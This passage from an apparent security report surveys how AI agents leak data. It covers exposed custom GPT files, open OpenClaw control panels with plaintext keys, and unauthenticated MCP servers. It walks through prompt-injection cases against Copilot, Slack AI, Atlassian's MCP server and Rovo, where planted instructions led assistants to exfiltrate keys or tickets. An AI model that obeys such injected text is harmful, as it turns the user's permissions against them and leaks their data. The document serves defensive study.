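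In another example from the 2023 forum thread, a GPT offering a well-known entrepreneur's advice had three text files, whose names showed that they held his top tweets, his podcasts and his blog posts. The podcast file was ten times the size of the blog file. The names revealed how the builder had made the product, but nothing secret about the entrepreneur, because all the material was public. A competitor who knew the names could have gathered the same material without downloading the files.

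Confidential files can reveal more. If a law firm's GPT had a file called "Harcourt merger questions.docx", the title would reveal a client and a deal. A manufacturer's "Model 7 repair manual, draft" would reveal a new product, and a retailer's "Refund exceptions" would show customers that the retailer makes exceptions to its published refund policy. If the refund file were only 200 words long, a customer could also guess that it listed just a few exceptions, and might try asking about likely ones.

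Builders don't always choose these names deliberately. Shen and colleagues found many images with the default file name from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. That name consists of the time and text of the request, so uploading the image also disclosed when the builder had made it and what they had asked for.

The researchers suggest that builders replace file names with random characters. This takes little effort and would have hidden the imaginary law firm's client, but file sizes and types would still be visible. It also causes problems for an agent that uses titles to choose between documents, or that cites its sources to users, since users can't identify a document from a random string.

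### Files as intellectual property

For many builders, a GPT's value lies in its uploaded files, because other people can write similar instructions but may not have the same training course or collection of technical notes. Yan and colleagues warn that a competitor could use leaked files to catch up without doing the original work, and that a criminal could build a convincing counterfeit GPT to collect users' personal details. Some builders had also put their rules against prompt injection in an uploaded file, so a leak could show an attacker which defences to get around.

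Other files belonged to someone else. Publishers had already complained about GPTs that contained their textbooks, and Shen and colleagues examined 566 of the PDFs they had obtained to see how common this was. They classed 163 (28.8%) as infringing, 365 as possibly legitimate and 38 as unknown. The PDFs classed as infringing included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training materials for certification exams costing more than $2,000.

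The paper's abstract describes 28.8% of "leaked files" as copyrighted, but the figure covers only those PDFs. The researchers classed a file as infringing if it contained an explicit notice, such as a ban on reproducing any part of it. The builder might still have had permission to upload such a file, for example if a training company uploaded its own course. The "possibly legitimate" group included research papers and lecture slides, many of which are presumably under copyright even without a notice. The true share under copyright is therefore probably well above 28.8%, and the share uploaded unlawfully is unknown.

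The most alarming examples also call for caution. Shen and colleagues mention "internal annual information forms" from a listed company worth about $400 million, but many Canadian listed companies have to publish a document called an annual information form. Yan and colleagues report internal bank audit records without saying which bank they came from or whether they were genuine.

Hiding file names from everyone would also make it harder for people outside OpenAI to spot copyright infringement. The names that exposed honest builders in 2023 would have helped a publisher find pirated copies of its books.

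### OpenAI's response and the position in 2026

Shen and colleagues reported the faults to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. They don't mention a fix, and it is unclear whether the faults remain in December 2026. In August, OpenAI's help page on creating GPTs had no download warning like the one from 2023, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI fixed the faults, since the upload screen may still show one.

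OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, and newer models may be better at refusing requests for files. Better refusals would help against visitors who ask for the files, and perhaps against downloads through Code Interpreter. Only a change to the service could have stopped leaks through the store listing, the opening message and the file search data, because the service sent these regardless of the model's response.

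Builders' reports don't settle the matter either. In an undated forum thread, *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*, the builder of a commercial GPT described tapping a cited source in the iPhone app and seeing the entire file, but seeing only its name on a Mac. The builder tested this from the account that owned the GPT, which ought to have access, so the test doesn't show what other users would see.

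The question will soon matter less, because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the change affects every ChatGPT plan. The standard date for Enterprise customers is 11 December 2026. Those with an approved deferral or covered by FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. Dates for other plans may differ.

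The replacements for custom GPTs are plugins, which combine instructions and reference files with connections to other services. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says builders may be able to transfer a GPT's published instructions and knowledge. New plugins in a company workspace start out private, and in a connected service, a plugin can read only what the connection allows. These limits should mean that fewer strangers come across a company's files.

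Colleagues may still be able to read more than the builder intended. Reference files can go into a plugin's skills, which are packages of instructions and supporting material. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* explains how to share a skill but doesn't say whether the people who receive it can open the supporting files. Builders would do well to review old uploads before transferring them, especially files they chose expecting only the GPT to read them.

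### Should builders treat uploaded files as public?

Builders have disagreed since 2023 about whether exposing a custom GPT's files is a problem. In the thread that alex-feel started, one participant argued that a custom GPT is meant to share its information, so giving people the files isn't very different from answering their questions. Another thought that public files would improve the GPT Store, because builders would have less reason to put a stolen book behind a chatbot and charge for it, and those with valuable data would have to build something better.

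By contrast, alex-feel could not see why OpenAI disclosed even the files' names and sizes. Also, a customer who gets an answer about one clause of a handbook has no obvious claim to the rest of the file.

Participants also disagreed, without much evidence on either side, about how easily a visitor could copy a file through the chat. Some thought it was hard because extracting a 200-page PDF in small portions was tricky, and one builder said they had not managed to break their own heavy security instructions. Another participant maintained that an attacker can always get past a builder's countermeasures.

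Later experience gives some support to the pessimist. The builder who started *Custom GPT vulnerability*, another forum thread, had written instructions that protected the GPT's prompt but not its files. A participant suggested a plausible reason: OpenAI's description of the file tool referred to files "uploaded by users". The model might therefore have treated the files as the visitor's. Shen and colleagues tested three sets of protective instructions that real builders had written. One set blocked every download when used alone but none when combined with any of three ordinary sets of instructions, so a builder who tested it alone would have wrongly concluded that the files were safe.

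It seems unfair to hold builders solely responsible. OpenAI suggested uploading internal content and restricted downloads to the GPT's owner, so builders had good reason to think the files were private. It would be hard to blame a small business for not inspecting its own network traffic. Builders are safer treating uploads as public, but that doesn't excuse a service that sends out files nobody requested.

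Participants in both the 2023 thread and the later iPhone thread recommend keeping files that must stay private on the builder's own server and letting the GPT request only what it needs. The builder can then limit the number of requests and log them. This setup protects the data only if the server also checks what each visitor is allowed to see. Tenable's travel agent fetched one reservation at a time and still exposed other customers' card details. Even with such checks, a patient visitor may be able to rebuild much of a document from ordinary answers.

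## Agent settings left open on the internet

An adversary who can read an agent's configuration can learn what it connects to without having to question the agent or trust its answers. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for one personal agent program on the public internet, and some showed any visitor the agent's connections and the credentials for them.

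### What the control panel is for

The agent was ClawdBot, which was soon renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. It is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computer or a rented server. Owners message it through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. According to HackingPassion, a security blog, the agent reads email, manages a calendar, checks its owner in for flights and remembers earlier conversations.

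The agent's central component is a program called the gateway. According to SOCRadar, a security company, the gateway routes messages, calls the language model, manages credentials and runs tools. The control panel is a web page where the owner can manage all this, view the configuration file and chat with the agent directly. It makes sense for the page to show everything, because only the owner should open it, normally on the machine where the agent runs.

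In practice, many gateways ended up reachable from the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify autonomous agents, gives three reasons: Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, was set up incorrectly; the gateway was installed in the cloud; or the owner chose to expose it. Owners who choose this aren't necessarily careless, since an assistant is more useful if they can manage it from anywhere.

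### How a proxy got around the login

Some owners had not turned on authentication, so anyone who found their panel could use it. Others had turned it on, but O'Reilly could still get into some of their panels.

*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that, by default, the gateway did not require strict authentication for connections from its own computer. This is convenient, and fairly safe while only the owner uses the computer. But people who put a program online often place a reverse proxy in front of it, which receives visitors' requests and passes them on. If the proxy runs on the same computer as the gateway, every request it passes on arrives from that computer. Unless the owner has set up both programs to track where each request came from, the gateway can't distinguish a stranger from the owner.

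The default seems at least as much to blame for this as the owner, although MITRE's term, "proxy misconfiguration", puts the mistake on the owner's side. Reverse proxies are a standard way to put a program online, and an owner who had turned on authentication had little reason to suspect that the panel was open.

### What O'Reilly found and what he could have done

MITRE records the case as AML.CS0048 and divides it into ten steps. O'Reilly carried out the first seven, from finding the panels to running commands. MITRE describes the last three as things he "could have" done.

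The configuration file, which the panel displayed, stored credentials in plain text. Across various panels O'Reilly found:

- keys for Anthropic's models, which let the holder use the models at the owner's expense;
- tokens for Telegram bots, the accounts through which the agent sends and receives Telegram messages;
- Slack credentials, which give whatever access to a workspace the owner had granted;
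- Signal device-linking addresses, which connect a further device to someone's Signal account.

O'Reilly then used the panel's chat to ask for the file that holds the agent's instructions, and the agent replied with its contents. It also showed him its environment variables, the settings an operating system passes to a program, and these contained secrets for more services. In at least one case the agent ran commands inside its container as root, the account with full rights. That alone did not give him control of the owner's computer.

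Unlike the agents that Zenity and Tenable built and then attacked themselves, these panels belonged to other people. *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes them as live administrative panels that anyone who knew where to look could reach. The case therefore shows that some real owners set up agents this way. MITRE still labels it an exercise because a researcher carried it out, and doesn't say how many panels' configurations he read.

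O'Reilly did not copy entire private conversation histories from the connected messaging apps, send messages in the owner's name, or alter the agent's chat history. The first two steps are plausible, though "entire" may be too strong for some apps. For example, a Telegram bot token controls the bot, not the owner's personal account. MITRE says the Anthropic keys would have allowed the third, but it is unclear how, because such a key is used to make and bill calls to a model, while OpenClaw stores its records on the owner's machine. An intruder would more likely have altered the history through the panel or the agent's own commands.

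MITRE classifies reading the configuration under stolen credentials and does not list Embedded Knowledge among the ten steps. But anyone who sees a Slack credential in an agent's settings also learns that the agent can reach a Slack workspace.

MITRE (2026), in a summary of its OpenClaw investigations, also describes an attack that could work on a panel strangers can't reach directly. On 1 February, the security company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could make the owner's browser send the attacker the token that protects the gateway. With that access, an adversary can change an agent's settings as well as read them, and the attacker's script turned off the requirement that the owner confirm dangerous commands.

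### How many panels were open

MITRE says O'Reilly found "hundreds" of panels. HackingPassion puts the figure at over 1,800, of which eight were completely open and 47 had working authentication, leaving most of them unaccounted for. O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services. It finds locked panels as readily as open ones, so neither total shows how many configuration files a stranger could have read.

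Criminals may have been looking for exposed settings at the same time. *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*, which Marr wrote for the security company Intruder, reports that within a week Intruder had seen compromised installations at several cloud providers, along with keys and some entire configuration files that anyone could read. Intruder sells scans for such mistakes, and Marr names no victims in the key points.

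Later counts are much larger. longform.social reports that the security company SecurityScorecard counted 135,000 exposed installations in February 2026, and that Censys, a company that scans the internet, confirmed 63,070 on 31 March. It describes this as a fall of about 53% and attributes it to owners moving their agents out of public view. But the two companies used different methods, so the difference may have little to do with owners' behaviour. *ASTELD* cites a report from late March of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations, nearly eight times the Censys figure for about the same time.

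The *ASTELD* figures also include more than 15,000 installations that an attacker could take over through known flaws. This number is closer to a measure of danger, but it covers attacks that run code on the machine, and a panel can reveal its settings without any such flaw. The counts do show that exposure went far beyond the panels O'Reilly first found. Some of the increase probably came from the agent's rapid growth in popularity.

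*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines security problems that OpenClaw users reported. Failures of access control, including exposed gateways and weak authentication, made up 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified, more than any other category. Reports of exposed sensitive data commonly mentioned keys, chats and configuration files. People choose what to report, so these shares don't show how common each problem is among all installations.

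### Why the settings contain keys

An agent that works unattended can't ask its owner for a password, so its harness must already have the credentials it needs. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) makes this point about email, cloud services and local tools, and warns that an attacker can reuse long-lived or unencrypted keys outside the agent.

The harness does not have to keep credentials in its configuration file. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* (ATLAS entry AML.T0083) mentions secret managers and encrypted vaults, which store a credential separately and supply it when a program needs it. According to MITRE, people often choose a less protected place because it is convenient. Someone trying out an assistant will probably paste the key wherever the instructions say to. Passwords also turn up in ordinary documents that an agent can search, but people usually leave them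 there by accident, whereas they put credentials in a configuration file because the harness needs them to work.

MITRE's list includes connection strings, which are a clear example of how a single file can both show what data exists and give access to it. A connection string is a line of text that a program uses to open a database, and it typically contains the server's address, the database's name, a user name and a password. For the imaginary personnel agent described earlier, this line would reveal that a database called "Redundancies 2027" exists, where it is, and how to log in.

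An adversary with that line no longer needs the agent, because they can log in to the database directly. Instructions to refuse certain questions and filters for prompt injections have no effect on that login, and the agent's own logs would not record it. Closing the panel afterwards doesn't help much, because a copied key keeps working until it expires or someone replaces it.

A configuration lists the services an agent is set up to use, but the list can be out of date. It may include a service that the owner stopped using months ago, or a key that has expired. A Slack credential also doesn't show which channels it opens or whether they contain anything interesting. To learn that, the adversary has to use the credential, which counts as collection rather than discovery.

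Attackers may be able to read even a configuration file on a private laptop. In AML.CS0045, another exercise in ATLAS, researchers hid instructions in a web page and had a user ask Cursor, an AI programming tool, to read it. The instructions led Cursor to find credential files in its own configuration and send them to the researchers' server. Cursor prompted the user before running the command, so an attentive user could have stopped the theft.

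### Configuration files in public repositories

Some owners publish their agent's settings themselves. A team may keep its agent configuration in a code repository on a site such as GitHub so that everyone on a project gets the same tools and data sources. If the repository is public, or later becomes public, anyone can read the configuration. Deleting an access key from the file may not hide it, because a repository normally keeps earlier versions.

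MITRE lists collecting such files as AML.T0002.002. An adversary can study them without contacting the agent or its owner, much as anyone could browse the directory of custom GPTs in 2023.

A file without keys may still reveal the names and addresses of internal services. But many published configurations are harmless examples with a placeholder instead of a key. MITRE's entry gives no figure for how many contain working credentials.

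Two cases suggest that people search for this material. For the security survey *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched GitHub for MCP configuration files as one way to find live servers to test. In a crime that ATLAS records as AML.CS0057, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 gathered customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI accounts. It is unclear from MITRE's summary whether any of the credentials came from an agent's configuration.

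### Why an MCP server lists what it offers

With MCP, an adversary may not need to find a configuration file, because a similar list is available from the MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents. When an agent's harness connects, it can request a list of the tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the details needed to call it. Servers can also list resources, which are pieces of data with their own addresses, such as a file or a database table.

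This design is sensible because it lets an agent use a service that the agent's developer has never seen. But if the server doesn't check who is asking, a stranger gets the same list. Knostic, a security company that scanned for such servers, wrote that they "publicly broadcast their capabilities".

Conventional web services can also publish descriptions of what they do, but Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that MCP makes these descriptions part of the protocol, and that one generic program can query any MCP server. An attacker can automate the search without first learning how each company built its service.

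Wiz found tools on one business intelligence platform that let an anonymous caller look up every connected database, its tables and their columns, and then run queries on them. The caller could learn the names and structure of the data before reading any of it.

Wiz also explains how a server can expose data without leaking a credential. Some servers store a database credential and use it for every request, regardless of who sent it, so the caller doesn't need it. The database can't distinguish these requests from any others the server makes, and there is no failed login to trigger an alert.

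### Surveys of open MCP servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted servers across the internet. In surveys from the same year, Wiz examined cloud environments, presumably those of its customers, and Padilla tested a smaller group of servers more closely.

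| Survey | Date | Servers found | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | See at least one tool on 11,379 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | Reach the tools without authentication on 3,233 (40.55%) |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 | Use tools with no credential on 106 (23%) |
| Wiz | Undated | No total given | See every tool on about 70%, get real data from about 42% |

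Zhou and colleagues provide the best estimate of how many servers require no login. They collected 28,715 possible servers from two search engines, sent each an opening message in the MCP format, and kept those that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 results by hand and found one mistake. Roughly half of the servers with authentication used OAuth, a standard way to give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The rest used fixed tokens or keys.

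Censys found more servers, and by 6 May its total had passed 21,000. It counted only services that completed the opening exchange with its scanner, so it would have missed servers that turned strangers away at that point. Its figures therefore don't establish that 91% of MCP servers lack a login. Padilla's count, the most recent of the dated surveys, has the same limitation. It drew on eleven sources, including directories where developers advertise their servers, and the mix may not resemble the internet as a whole.

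Padilla also reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of those servers asked for a key or token instead. Padilla counts 687 tools that can run system commands without access controls, the same as the number of "system control" services that Censys counted in April. This may be a coincidence, but it would be unwise to treat the two as independent findings.

Wiz comes closest to measuring discovery and collection separately. About 70% of the exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, while about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool. On many servers, a stranger could therefore learn what the agent had access to but apparently not retrieve it. Wiz adds that anonymous access isn't always a mistake, since some servers provide only public information, such as weather forecasts or public documentation. Only about 10% of the exposed servers led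 to a sensitive system.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One server, which a company had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, telephone numbers and home or business addresses. Wiz reached a named person's retirement balance on one server and a list of unresolved security problems on another. Wiz did not try any tools that change or delete records, so it is unknown whether those would have worked for a stranger.

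Censys sorted the servers by the names of their tools without running any, so its counts reflect only what the servers advertised. The largest group, with 1,776 services, dealt with data and knowledge. Within that group, 1,056 offered ways to query databases and 642 stored agents' memories. Smaller groups handled email (145), recruitment and personnel (56) and customer relationship management (43). Censys said it could only hope that many of the database tools had no real database behind them.

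An attacker who relies on such lists can be fooled too. One server in the Censys data had a name suggesting a company's live systems, and its displayed configuration appeared to contain many keys. Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract and study attackers.

Honeypots provide some of the little evidence on whether attackers are interested. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) discusses an experiment by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. GreyNoise set up one MCP server with no login, one that required a key, and one that looked like a developer's machine with an exposed key. By November 2025 it had seen no attack aimed specifically at MCP. mbgsec found it odd that GreyNoise hadn't even seen scans by security companies, and noted that it hadn't tested server code published on GitHub. Much has changed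 since then, and an attacker could contact servers across the internet as at least three of the four surveys did.

### What the protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional, so an MCP server need not have a login. A server that adopts authorisation must tell clients where to obtain an access token, check every token it receives, and reject any that have expired or that another service issued. Clients should ask only for the permissions they need.

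These rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. For a server that runs on the user's own machine, the standard recommends taking credentials from environment variables. People often write those variables into the agent's configuration file, so following this advice tends to produce the kind of file that O'Reilly read.

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, required no authentication, and the March 2025 version added OAuth. Wiz attributes the open servers partly to age, because nearly all of those it found still used the first version. But 89.4% of the servers Censys found used the March 2025 version. An MCP client and server agree on a version when they connect, so each result may partly reflect which version the scanner proposed. A newer version wouldn't have secured these servers unless their operators had also turned authorisation on.

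The July 2026 version of MCP tightened its authorisation rules. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements, such as having a client check which authorisation service sent a response. Tabata regards them as clarifications of established practice, not new ideas. They don't protect servers that have no login, but they make existing logins safer. That seems worthwhile, since Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in the login process of every one of the 119 OAuth servers they tested.

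The same version also removed the opening exchange between client and server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Zhou and colleagues, Censys and Padilla all used that exchange to recognise MCP servers. Anyone who repeats their surveys will need another test for servers that support only the new version, and a drop in the count might only mean that the old test missed them.

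## Assistants that search a whole company

Vendors advertise what Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI and Atlassian's agent tools can search, so attackers don't need an open control panel to find out. Copilot covers a user's email, calendar, Teams chats and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Slack AI covers messages and, since August 2024, uploaded files and connected drives. Atlassian's tools work with Jira, where teams track tasks and support requests, and with Confluence, a company wiki.

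According to MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, attackers can identify the sources behind a RAG system from public documentation or from references in the system's answers. But a vendor's website can't show what a particular company keeps in those sources. A RAG database can include most of an organisation's internal documents, according to MITRE's *RAG Databases*. To find out what it contains, an attacker has to get the assistant to search it, so discovery and collection tend to happen together.

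### Permissions borrowed from the user

These assistants normally search with their user's permissions. Copilot always works as a signed-in user, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025). Slack AI searches the public and private data that its user can access (Willison, 2024). An AI tool used through Atlassian's MCP server also acts with its user's permissions.

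Two employees can therefore ask the same question and get different answers. A warehouse worker who asks about salaries might get the pay scale from the staff handbook, while the finance director might get the payroll spreadsheet. This design is safer than that of Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent, which used the same access for every stranger who emailed it.

The design depends on the company having set sensible permissions. Suppose a manager shared a folder with the whole company and later saved a redundancy plan there. Any employee could open the plan, but few would know that it existed or where to look. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* makes this point about overshared libraries, stale project sites and old external links, which often went unnoticed until someone searched for them.

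An assistant makes that search much easier. It can search everything the employee can open, and because it matches by meaning, the employee doesn't need to know the file's name or exact wording. Someone who asks whether their team's budget is changing might receive a summary of the redundancy plan. This breaks no permissions, but it exposes a file that had stayed private only because nobody could find it.

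### How passwords get into searchable documents

People write passwords where they or their colleagues will need them, such as an email to a new employee, a wiki page about restarting a server, or a message to themselves. If the company then connects its mail, wiki and chat to an assistant, the passwords become searchable too.

MITRE ATLAS lists two techniques for extracting credentials through an AI system. *RAG Credential Harvesting* (AML.T0082) covers credentials in internal documents that a company has inadvertently added to a RAG database. *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* (AML.T0098) covers credentials that an agent can fetch through its tools, from places such as SharePoint, Google Drive, GitHub, email, Slack or a note-taking app. To remove an exposed password, deleting it from the original document is enough if the agent reads that document through a tool, but a RAG database may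 keep its own copy until the next refresh, or longer if it retains superseded documents, as LinkedIn's does.

An attacker may not have to ask for a password to get one. If someone asks how to log in to the payroll system, the most relevant passage could well be the one that contains the login details, and a retrieval system working as intended would rank it first.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, has published some of the few measurements of credentials leaked in workplace tools. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), it reports that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 began outside code repositories, in Slack, Jira, Confluence and similar tools. These incidents were 13% more likely to be classed as critical than leaks in code. The 28% is a share of incidents, so it doesn't show how many Slack workspaces or wikis contain a working password.

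The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives a figure more relevant to attackers. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. People are probably less careful when they expect only colleagues to read what they write. If so, other internal stores, such as wikis and shared folders, may also contain credentials, though not necessarily at the same rate. The figures also don't cover overshared files in general, most of which contain no credential.

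### SharePoint agents in an intruder's hands

Pen Test Partners, a British company that clients hire to attack their systems, described in 2025 how its testers use SharePoint's AI agents. The testers most often encountered the default agent, which answers questions about the contents of one SharePoint site. Organisations were getting these agents as they bought Copilot licences, often without realising it.

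The testers used the default agents mainly as a better search tool, to find passwords, other secrets and old penetration test reports. These reports are especially useful because they may list weaknesses that the company never fixed. Pen Test Partners was working on real clients' systems, so this is evidence that some companies keep passwords where an agent can find them, though it doesn't show how many do.

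Office 365 for IT Pros, which had taken Zenity's Copilot Studio attack seriously, was much less impressed this time. It objected that an attacker has to sign in to a licensed user's account before using Copilot at all, and that poorly protected SharePoint files were already a known problem. Its later commentary, *Why Copilot Access to "Restricted" Passwords Isn't as Big an Issue*, lists three assumptions behind the test: an attacker has broken in, the company has managed its systems poorly, and it has not used the available protective tools. Office 365 for IT Pros thought administrators should worry more about employees uploading company files to ChatGPT.

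Much of this is right. The agents didn't give the testers any access that the stolen account lacked, and a patient intruder could have searched the same sites by hand. But intruders often have limited time before someone notices them, so a tool that finds the password file in a minute makes a stolen account more valuable. GitGuardian's figures also suggest that poor management is common.

The assumption about signing in has proved less reliable. In the three ATLAS cases below, the attacker never had the victim's account, but wrote instructions that the victim's assistant read and followed with the victim's permissions.

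### An unopened email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

*Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024), presented at the Black Hat security conference, describes Zenity's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ATLAS lists as AML.CS0026. Copilot was already publicly known to search email. According to MITRE, the researchers learned that it indexes every message that arrives in an inbox, even if the recipient never opens it. An outsider could therefore add content to Copilot's index by sending an email.

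The researchers also needed to know how Copilot handled what it found. They probed it and studied its answers to identify the function that searches company data, the label it gives to emails in the results, and the markers that separate the parts of its prompt. They developed the attack on a separate copy of Copilot, where the eventual victim could not notice it. Every customer gets essentially the same product, so an attacker can learn these details by buying a licence.

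They then wrote an email that appeared to answer a question about a supplier's bank details but gave a false account number. The email also contained a prompt injection, disguised so the recipient wouldn't see it. When an employee asked Copilot for the supplier's details, the search retrieved the email. The injection instructed Copilot to use only that email and to make its citation look trustworthy. MITRE's last step, in which the employee sends money to the wrong account, is a possible consequence that didn't actually happen.

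In this attack, knowledge of a data source helped the attacker insert false information, whereas Zenity's later attack on Copilot Studio extracted real information. The attacker also had to guess what the employee would ask. Some requests are easy to predict, and Bargury gives the example of asking for a summary of one's email. Predicting a question about a particular supplier's bank details would take some knowledge of the company's business.

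Bargury's slides also list restrictions that made theft harder, such as a ban on links and images in answers and a rule limiting web access to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Halfway through the talk, Bargury still counted both getting in from outside and getting data out as failures. The email solved the problem of getting in. Instead of getting data out, the researchers settled for controlling the answer, which was enough to mislead an employee.

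Neither the slides nor MITRE's list of steps includes a reply from Microsoft. The company evidently knew that attackers could get in through email, because Bargury's slide on the subject refers to a talk by Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer.

### A key in a private Slack channel

In August 2024, the AI security company PromptArmor showed that one member of a Slack workspace could use another member's assistant to steal an API key from a private channel (AML.CS0035). According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the victim had posted the key, which gives a program access to a service, in a channel with no other members.

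The attacker had an ordinary account in the same workspace and couldn't open that channel. They created a public channel and posted one message, worded so that Slack AI would find it when someone asked about such a key. The message also contained instructions for how to answer. Nobody else had to join the channel, because Slack lets all members search public channels, and Slack AI searches them on members' behalf.

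When the victim asked for the key, Slack AI retrieved both the private message and the attacker's public one and put them in the same prompt. It then followed the attacker's instructions and displayed what looked like an error message, with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so if the victim clicked it, the key went to the attacker's server.

Slack AI never showed the attacker anything from the private channel. The permissions worked as intended and limited its search to what the victim was entitled to see, which included the attacker's message.

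The attacker knew beforehand only that Slack AI searched both kinds of channel. They didn't need to know that the key existed, and would learn of it only when it arrived. The bait in PromptArmor's test named the service that the key was for, so it relied on a good guess. PromptArmor thinks an attacker might get other secrets without naming them, because the victim's search also brought up other messages about keys. That seems plausible, but PromptArmor doesn't report testing it.

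The victim would have had trouble tracing the attack. Slack AI cited only the victim's own private message, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, where the bait concerned messages from the victim's manager, the answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random. If citations sometimes omit the text that caused an attack, a company can't rely on them to reveal it.

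PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. That same day, Slack AI began including uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor thought this would increase the risk, because an outsider might hide instructions in a PDF that an employee later uploaded. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change, so it could not confirm this.

Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that any member can search messages in public channels, and called this "intended behavior". That was true, but it didn't address PromptArmor's complaint that a public message could be used to extract information from a private channel. PromptArmor published its account the next day, six days after its first report. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch the day after publication. Six days is a short time to give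 a vendor, but publication seems to have prompted a fix when the private report had not.

### A support ticket that asked for all the others

The Slack attacker needed an account in the workspace, but in AML.CS0039 an outsider needed only a customer support form. Atlassian launched its MCP server in May 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes its promise that users could "summarize work, create issues or pages, and perform multi-step actions". In June, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack that used these abilities.

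MITRE records that the researchers first read about the product. They learned that the server connected AI models to Jira Service Management, Atlassian's system for support tickets, and to Confluence. It could summarise, classify and reply to tickets. An attacker could infer that an agent handling one ticket could probably read others, and that it could write replies the customer would see. The researchers also found through an ordinary web search that many companies had public support portals.

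Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*, describe an attacker who submitted a ticket containing a prompt injection. A support engineer used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, connected through the MCP server, to help resolve the ticket. The model followed the injection, used the engineer's permissions to collect the details of other tickets, and posted them as a reply to the attacker's ticket. The attacker read the reply on the portal like any other customer.

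This attack needed neither an email tool nor a link for the victim to click. Replying to a ticket is a normal part of support work, and the data appeared in a reply that the company allowed the outsider to see. The attacker learned nothing about this company's tickets until the reply appeared. The amount leaked would depend on the engineer's access, so someone who could see only one product's tickets would leak fewer than someone who could see them all.

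Cato staged the attack and sells a product that can block it. Waizel and colleagues don't say how many companies had connected an AI model to their portals, and a public portal alone doesn't make a company vulnerable. They say the risk isn't specific to one vendor, and the form-based attacks on Microsoft's and Salesforce's agents support this.

In an undated note to customers that doesn't name Cato, Atlassian calls connecting AI programs to its products "a customer-elected action" and warns that models are highly susceptible to prompt injection. It recommends giving the AI only the access it needs and getting human approval before any action that changes data. An approval step would have stopped Cato's attack if the engineer had read the reply before allowing it, but the agent would already have collected the tickets.

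Atlassian had invited customers to connect the AI, though the choice was theirs. An engineer who asked for help with a ticket was using the server for one of its advertised purposes. The note offers precautions but doesn't announce a fix.

### Fifty possible connections

Vendor documentation shows which data sources a product can connect to, but a particular company may use only a few of them. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, can draw on more than 50 platforms. An attacker who reads Atlassian's catalogue can't tell whether a company has connected Slack, Google Drive, both or neither.

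Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) shows how an attacker might narrow down which data sources an assistant can search. Researchers at Varonis, a data security company, found that one click on a link could open Rovo in an employee's session and run instructions contained in the link, with no warning from Rovo. The researchers then asked Rovo to list its data sources. The list contained Jira, Confluence, Bitbucket (a store for code), Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases, uploaded files, web pages and archives.

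These sources may not all have been connected to the account Varonis used. The list includes "web pages" and "archives", so it could partly describe what Rovo can do in general. An attacker might have to search each source to find out which ones are connected. The researchers also looked through Rovo's tools and found a research agent that could browse the web, which gave them a way to get data out. Varonis says it usually met little or no resistance.

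Varonis published its findings on 7 August 2026, and Atlassian has fixed the flaw. Varonis says customers can't fully uninstall Rovo, so a company that wants to reduce the risk has to limit what Rovo can reach.

### SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar problem. In June 2025, Goldman reported EchoLeak, the Aim Labs attack mentioned earlier, in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes another attack on Copilot, in which one click on a link let an attacker take data from an employee's mailbox. The link led to Microsoft's real website, so software that blocks suspicious links was unlikely to stop it.

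SearchLeak combined three flaws:

1. The link could put text into Copilot's search box. Copilot treated this text as instructions as well as something to search for, so the attacker could tell it to find an email and place the email's title in the address of an image.
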